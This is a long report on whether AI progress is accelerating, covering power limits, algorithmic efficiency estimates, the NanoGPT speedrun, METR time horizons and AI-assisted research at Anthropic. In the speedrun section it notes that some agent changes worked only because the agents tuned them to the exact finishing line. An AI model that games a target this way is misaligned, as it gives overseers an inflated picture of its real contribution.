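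Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家, so a shortage of text does not yet limit their size. Developers can still run short of particular kinds of text for smaller models, and they often train these models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to use.

Electricity is likely to limit the largest training runs first. A gigawatt can power roughly half a million chips like Nvidia's B200, including their cooling and networking. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, these chips do about 4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. Training once on all the public text would therefore take about seven gigawatts over the same period, or less with later chips. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts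 by 2030.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the tightest constraint. Such a run would use about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and roughly 800 trillion tokens, or nearly three passes through the stock of public text. If loss falls as a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, this increase over GPT-4 would lower the loss by 37%.

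Beyond that point, developers would need new power stations, more efficient chips or training runs spread over many sites, and enough revenue to pay for them. If power and budgets stopped growing and compute rose only 49% a year (the recent rate of improvement in chip performance per dollar), the loss would fall by about 2% a year under the scaling law, instead of the 7% expected when compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Any faster decline would have to come from better algorithms.

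## Better algorithms and the effort of finding them

Developers can also lower a model's loss by improving the training method or the training text. Researchers can't observe the size of these improvements directly, so they usually infer it as the part of progress that compute doesn't explain. They compare older and newer models that perform equally well, and attribute the reduction in training compute to better methods and data.

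### What is left after compute

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this idea to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' scores on standard text-prediction tests. Starting from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, they assumed that a later model performs as if it were larger and trained on more text than it was, and estimated how fast this advantage grew.

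In their results, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 months, or from a 64-fold gain a year to a 1.5-fold one. Between 2014 and 2023 the central estimate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain, while the compute in large training runs grew about a million-fold. The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a yearly rate over nine years, and no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

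A leftover of this kind includes any errors in the rest of the calculation. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. In practice, developers with better methods may also have more chips, so the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, addresses this objection in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than he estimated.

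The leftover also includes better training data. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities while using about 3% of the compute. By the usual measure this is a more than thirtyfold gain, although BERT had to be trained first. Ho thinks better data may explain most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. He isn't certain, because some studies that tried to exclude imitation and machine-written training text still found very fast progress.

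### Estimates from three to ten times a year

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 2.8-fold figure with a later guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a later estimate of about threefold from *The Price of Progress*. The three figures measure different things, so the later two support the first less than their similarity suggests. Amodei was giving an insider's impression, and *The Price of Progress* based its estimate on the prices users pay to run openly available models, after removing the effect of falling hardware prices.

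Ho's best guess is that the whole training process, including the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, becomes about ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He has doubts about this estimate too. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Comparing GPT-3 with the much later gpt-oss-20b, two OpenAI models that used similar amounts of training compute, gives a smaller gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

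Other estimates are more extreme in both directions. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain at 16- to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6-fold. Both could be right, because they measure different things. MIRI measured how little computing power developers need to match a level of ability that others have already reached, which they can do partly by training on a stronger model's answers. Gundlach held the data and the size of the model fixed, which excludes most of those gains.

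### Methods that pay off only at scale

All these estimates give efficiency as a single multiple, but some methods save a much larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. For example, a new method could save nothing in a run of 10^20 operations, but have an efficiency multiple that doubles each time the run gets ten times larger.

| Training compute with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Measured gain |
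|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 10^20 | 1-fold |
| 10^21 | 2 × 10^21 | 2-fold |
| 10^22 | 4 × 10^22 | 4-fold |
| 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 | 8-fold |

If a company adopts the method at 10^21 operations and then makes its training runs a hundred times larger, the gain will rise from twofold to eightfold, even if its researchers discover nothing else. If its training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, its measured efficiency rises about 57% a year. A chart of that efficiency would show steady progress in algorithms, although all the progress after the initial discovery would come from buying more chips.

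Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much of the historical record this explains. They began with a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. Most improved efficiency less than twofold. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the design that dominated language modelling before 2017. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

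They then trained the transformer and the LSTM at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer. As they lowered the target loss, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Removing the components that researchers had added to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed how it scaled.

Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. This is the product of three factors: 352 from switching from the LSTM to an early transformer, 3.7 from balancing model size against training text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, and about 2.6 from everything else. Measured in doublings, 88% of the gain comes from the first two changes, whose benefits grow with scale. In a run of 10^16 operations, tiny by current standards, the same changes might bring only a 20-fold gain, less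 than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

These totals are uncertain. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments stop below 10^17 operations, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extend the curve about 100,000-fold. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930-fold, twice the current one. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, which may exaggerate the gap. The experiments also left out improvements in data, which could greatly reduce the compute needed. Ho points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

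The older evidence fits the idea that one design change mattered most. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the pace of progress and found a pronounced one only when they split their data at the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared.

Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its rate of progress relative to them is zero.

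If training compute stopped growing, the gains from scaling up old discoveries would stop too, leaving researchers only the improvements they could still find for runs of the present size. They might also miss good methods, because a method that helps only in large runs can look useless in a small test. This weakens the case for self-sustaining acceleration, since part of the past growth in efficiency came from adding chips, and an r calculated from that growth is too high if the number of chips stops growing.

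### How large the correction is

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that r needs a downward correction but thinks it is small. The size of the correction depends on how much compute grows between when researchers discover a method and when they measure its benefit. In one of his invented examples, a method brings a 1.1-fold gain when researchers discover it and a fourfold gain after training runs have grown a thousandfold. Anyone who measured only at the end would greatly overestimate the method's gain on the original chips.

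Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new model with their previous methods, so compute has much less time to grow between the two. Suppose a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. It could remove the effect of scale by running the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

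In this example, the correction lowers r by about a quarter, since r depends on continuous growth rates. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 1.1, and one of 1.2 would fall below the threshold of 1. Measuring more often reduces the error. If the company measured every four months and improvements arrived evenly, it would overstate the yearly gain by about 10% instead of 33%, and r by about a tenth.

Davidson's argument works for measurements inside companies, if they are as frequent as he supposes. It doesn't work for estimates like that of Ho and colleagues, which fit a single trend to a decade of models while compute grew enormously. He asks companies to publish the corrected comparison, which would replace his invented numbers with real ones.

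### Estimates of r for software

Besides the Stockfish chess program, Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four kinds of software. Two, computer vision and reinforcement learning, belong to AI. The others are SAT solvers, which search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a given fleet.

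| Field | Measured progress | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Efficiency doubled every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Efficiency in using experience doubled every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Efficiency doubled every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Efficiency doubled every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

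All four medians are above 1, but only the SAT solver interval lies entirely above 1, and that estimate has a weak basis. To get it, Erdil and colleagues combined a published statement that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware with the two-year doubling of Moore's law. For each field, they had only a single average rate of progress. They started with a deliberately vague assumption, under which r could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.03 and 37, and used that rate to narrow the range.

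They measured effort by counting the people who published papers on each subject, which leaves out the computers those people used. This omission matters most in AI. Their figures imply that the number of authors in computer vision grew about 1.9-fold a year. If half of research spending went on compute, and this compute grew 4.5-fold a year, as it did for the largest training runs, then total effort grew about 2.9-fold a year. Simple division then gives an r of about 0.9 instead of 1.4.

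For language models, the uncertainty about efficiency growth also makes r uncertain. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's 2025 paper on automated AI research, point out that existing estimates assume software progress of only threefold a year, which Epoch AI also considers too low. If research effort grows fourfold a year, threefold progress gives an r of 0.8 and tenfold progress gives 1.7. Ho's full range of 2- to 50-fold progress gives an r from 0.5 to 2.8. Faster progress raises r, but the correction for scale lowers it, and Ho considers the net effect unclear. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) attributes the experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence, since earlier work relied on flawed data and models.

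### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has unusually good data on both effort and results. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a set loss on a fixed collection of web text. They may change the model's design and how it is trained. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

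In a July 2026 study, METR estimated how much human work this took. It interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the hours spent on each record from the code and the discussion around it. The AI's estimates were too low for the six records that the contributors could check, so METR raised every estimate by 58%. The total was about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour.

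The first 18 or so records cost about $200 for each 1% reduction in training time, when contestants were mostly importing techniques that other researchers had already developed. Since then, each 1% has taken about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, but that cost has stayed about the same while the training time more than halved. METR infers that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, was close to 0 over this stretch. Kurzweil's equations use that value, though METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

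Over the whole contest, the effort needed for a 1% speedup rose about twelvefold. If the research equation holds with a λ of 1, this implies a β of roughly 1.5 and an r of about 0.7. However, the early effort is understated because it leaves out the work of the people who invented the imported techniques, and counting that work would lower β. The later effort is also incomplete, because METR's total for all 38 contestants excludes about 500 hours that one contributor had spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas.

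Both contributors said that experience had not made the next improvement quicker to find. Their tools and intuition got better, but the remaining ideas became scarcer. The effort needed for each improvement may therefore have stayed steady because the feedback Kurzweil describes offset the exhaustion of easy solutions that Tainter expects. AI may also have helped, since it produced at least one of the later records.

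### What AI agents added for $10,000

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78, from March 2026, which trained the model in about 86 seconds. Each worked alone for up to five days with 32 chips. To compare them with people, METR used an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people for the same money below that budget, and less above it.

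OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did not reduce the training time, as their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, with expenditure horizons of about $2,300 and $3,300 respectively. Paying people $10,000 for the same work would have produced an estimated speedup of about 4%.

Returns to spending on the agents fell quickly. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget added a roughly similar speedup, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 helped about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000, at five times the cost. The agents mostly adjusted settings. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely different combinations of the same few numbers. It also rewrote the code that feeds text to the chips, in response to how long each training step took, and the contest's maintainer considered this a good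 contribution. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's. Some of the other changes worked only because the agents had tuned them to the exact finishing line.

The expenditure horizon depends heavily on the cost of human work, which is uncertain. If people could achieve a 1% speedup for $1,000, the horizon would be $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5. If it cost them $10,000, the horizons would be $14,400 and $9,400. The agents also wasted money on experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a more efficient set-up to make the same improvements cheaper but not to produce many more of them.

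These results are evidence of steeply diminishing returns to running a given model for longer. They are weaker evidence about returns to building better models. GPT-5 gained nothing and GPT-5.5 gained 1%, and developers have released stronger models since July.

The contest is also a poor guide to some of the most valuable research. Contestants can test an idea in two minutes, whereas a laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars to learn whether a method works in its largest runs. A method that helps only at scale would fail in the speedrun, and the fixed training text rules out most gains from better data. Some discoveries are still useful outside the contest. Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's values during training, first appeared in the speedrun, and developers now use it widely. METR tested the agents without human partners, but a researcher who picked out an agent's best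 ideas might achieve more than either could alone.

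## Whether AI capabilities are improving faster

The NanoGPT speedrun covers one narrow problem. To tell whether AI models in general are improving faster, researchers need a scale that can measure both the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of 2026. The two most widely used are METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

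### How METR builds the time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to complete the tasks as fast as they can. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses expert estimates.

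Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In a research note, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and k are values fitted to each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The value of k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/k).

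Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which makes k about 0.6. The curve predicts that it has a 66% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour one.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, though AI agents usually finish several times faster. The model's 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length, and its chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

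### The record since 2019

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The following January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. By May 2026 the best models were succeeding at most of these long tasks too, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, then tested public models for METR on new, harder tasks. They found horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

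| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 report | New, harder | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Growth since 2024 has been much faster than over the whole period, whichever tasks METR uses. But the November rate is no faster than METR's earlier estimates for the years since 2024. Growth in the horizon of public models therefore seems to have sped up around 2024 and then continued at a roughly steady exponential rate.

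Estimates of a single model's time horizon are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cuts the model's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set, and estimated the times for the rest.

Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve fitted to the results. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which lowered its 80% horizon and raised its 50% horizon.

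Errors of this size affect the trend much less. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was about 4 minutes, so the rise to 27 hours is about 400-fold. Even if one of those figures were off by a factor of three, the rise would still be at least about 130-fold.

A more serious doubt is whether multiplying human task time by the same factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. The best models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated the speedup around 2024. This can't explain the later growth from one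 hour to 27 hours, because beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time.

### A single score from many benchmarks

The ECI uses a similar curve but doesn't require timing anyone. Its statistical model assigns a capability to each AI model and a difficulty to each benchmark, and predicts scores from the gap between them. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If being 10 points above the difficulty raises the score to 73%, then being 20 points above raises it to 88%, and 30 points to 95%. Epoch AI fits all the results together, so it can compare models that took different tests and add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones.

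The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so GPT-5's higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable.

For models built with similar methods, the ECI rises nearly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, for example, each further point takes about 26% more compute than the last. Exponentially growing inputs should therefore produce a steady rise in the index, even though each additional unit of compute adds fewer points than the one before.

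### Straight lines, curves and breaks

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, including a single straight line, a line with a break in it, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a quadratic, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. Because the horizon series is a logarithm, an exponential curve there would mean that the horizon itself grows as a double exponential, like Kurzweil's.

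A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. It also selected the models in four different ways, such as counting only record-setters or only the main releases of three companies, and checked whether dropping some of the data changed the ranking.

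Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. All four ways of selecting models showed that progress had sped up. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual series, so the data don't settle whether progress sped up gradually or shifted to a faster rate with reasoning models.

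Two straight lines mean that a new method raised the pace of improvement once, as Kurzweil's account of successive paradigms would roughly suggest, but his double exponential requires the pace to keep rising.

WeirdML V2 showed no speedup. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests developers have not focused training on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the rate of progress hard to detect.

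More recent data from one company suggest a further acceleration. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's own version of the index rises 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes the speedup mostly to AI's help with research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two of METR's cautions: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

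Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change of pace before or after. Results from Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting increase in pace more likely, but they cover only a short period.

### How the unit changes the answer

The same progress can look linear on the ECI and exponential on the time horizon. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. If the index rises 15 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months. Over three years at that rate, the index gains 45 points and the horizon grows about 500-fold.

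Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how small gains can produce such large ones. Suppose a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of getting through n steps is p^n. Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives:

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Gain over the previous row | Steps before the chance of an error-free run falls to 50% |
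|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 7 |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 |

Once a model's accuracy on each step is high, halving its error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can complete. If accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99%, the second gain is a tenth of the first, but each gain lets the model complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

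The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but the accuracy of even the best openly available model tested this way fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer, with no sign of diminishing gains across the few sizes tested.

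The models' accuracy also fell as they went along, partly because they reacted to their own errors. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. In a version with many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

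This makes it plausible that falling error rates drive the growth in time horizons, but METR's results don't fit the simple formula. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, or nearly four hours for Opus 4.6. METR estimated little more than one hour. Models evidently fail some short tasks for reasons other than accumulated errors, such as lacking a particular skill.

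Sinha and colleagues argue that the length of the tasks a model can complete may be a better guide to economic value than its accuracy, since employers often pay people for their time. If they are right, more spending could be justified even if returns in accuracy diminish steeply. On this measure, the returns to AI development look fairly constant, because the horizon has grown about tenfold a year and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective training compute, which includes better algorithms, grew slightly faster. The comparison is rough because their estimate leaves out much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning.

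### Why a test with a ceiling shows diminishing returns

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reaches the opposite conclusion using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The yearly gain in the best score fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi takes this as evidence for diminishing returns and against an intelligence explosion.

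But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%. The best models scored about 44% in 2020 and close to 90% by 2024, so no improvement in AI could have added another 16 points in 2025. A rise of 16.1 points from 44% removes 29% of the wrong answers, and a rise of 3.6 points from 88% removes 30%, so the two gains are similar by that measure. The spending figures also cover the whole industry, and little of that money went towards raising MMLU scores.

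The same objection applies to optimists who cite a new benchmark on which scores rise from 5% to 60% in a year. Scores on a test with a floor and a ceiling tend to follow an S-curve even when the underlying ability rises steadily, so progress appears to accelerate at first and slow down later.

### Benchmarks and real research

Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, in November 2026, that the time horizon and forecasts based on it greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research, he put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised his OpenAI estimate to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's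 80% horizon had grown far more slowly since June than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows much faster improvement on longer tasks. The last two rows of the table below come from fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths for the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
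| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are rough because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than those measured, but they are consistent with Naam's finding of slow growth. OpenAI's agents seem to be getting much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. Success rates also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

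METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. AI does worse on messier tasks or when people judge the whole result. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes other differences that METR's original paper lists. The tasks involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources, and rarely punish a single mistake. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers.

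METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. But models remain weak at tasks where only people can judge success. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models in its November tests to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

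Part of Naam's gap may come from how people estimate task length. METR times capable newcomers, who need time to learn each task. Naam cites an estimate that someone already familiar with the work may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI measures tasks by the time its own researchers would need, this difference could explain up to a factor of ten in the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of about three to be explained by messier work. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold success rates down.

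Even the full gap between the real horizon and today's benchmark level is only about five doublings. The real horizon would close that gap in about 18 months if it grew as fast as METR's, but would take about nine years at the rate implied for OpenAI's 80% horizon, which rose by about a quarter in seven months. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how fast reliability improves.

Marcus makes a related objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that success half the time is a low bar. METR replies that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and that it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, though the curve is least reliable there.

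### What holds in any unit

A smooth change of unit can turn a straight line into a curve, or the reverse, but it can't create or remove a sudden break. The break when reasoning models arrived is therefore firmer evidence of acceleration than any of the smooth curves. It appears in three series with different scales, although these are not fully independent because they are all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Kurzweil's supporters can fairly say that AI progress on checkable problems sped up when many people expected it to slow down.

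Tainter's supporters can point out that each ECI point takes a larger increase in compute than the last, and that the benefit to users may depend more on how reliably an agent completes tasks than on how long those tasks are. Suppose an agent attempts a task that would take a researcher three hours, and the researcher needs 30 minutes to check the result. At a 23% success rate, the agent saves an average of 11 minutes per attempt. At 46%, it saves 53 minutes, almost five times as much. If checking takes 90 minutes, the researcher loses time on average at both rates.

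## AI doing AI research

Researchers at AI companies use such agents too, and can spend the time they save building the next model. A more capable model helps them write code, run experiments and find better training methods. With better methods, they can train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model helps them more in the next round. Good's and Kurzweil's arguments both relied on such a loop, but until 2026 outsiders had little evidence of how strong it was inside an AI company.

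### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR staff examine its internal data. According to extracts from METR's assessment that Zvi Mowshowitz published, they saw the scores of unreleased models, records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount, and figures for spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

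METR's main measurement is a 1.9-fold speedup in Anthropic's progress on its own version of the ECI. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR is confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute. Infobae reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the present speedup comes from the use of AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and it thinks other causes played a large part when the speedup began in late 2025. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, so any such estimate depends heavily on judgement. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists their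 research and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that such contributions will soon matter more.

METR looked for anything that might stop further progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, of new algorithms, or of compute for training and experiments. It found no significant bottleneck. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

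Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He writes that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

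There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, and that it criticised Anthropic's public August risk report for understating the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, so they were probably not looking to confirm what they already believed.

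### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to its codebase as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

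The amount of research represented by eight times as much code depends on how far code can substitute for other work. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, eight times as much code would mean eight times as many projects. But if output is proportional to code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3), eight times as much code with the same amount of other work only doubles output. If half of the new code is padding, output rises by a factor of only about 1.6.

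Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. He also assumes that today's code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree.

Direct tests of research skill are more informative about what the models can do. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

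In another experiment, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

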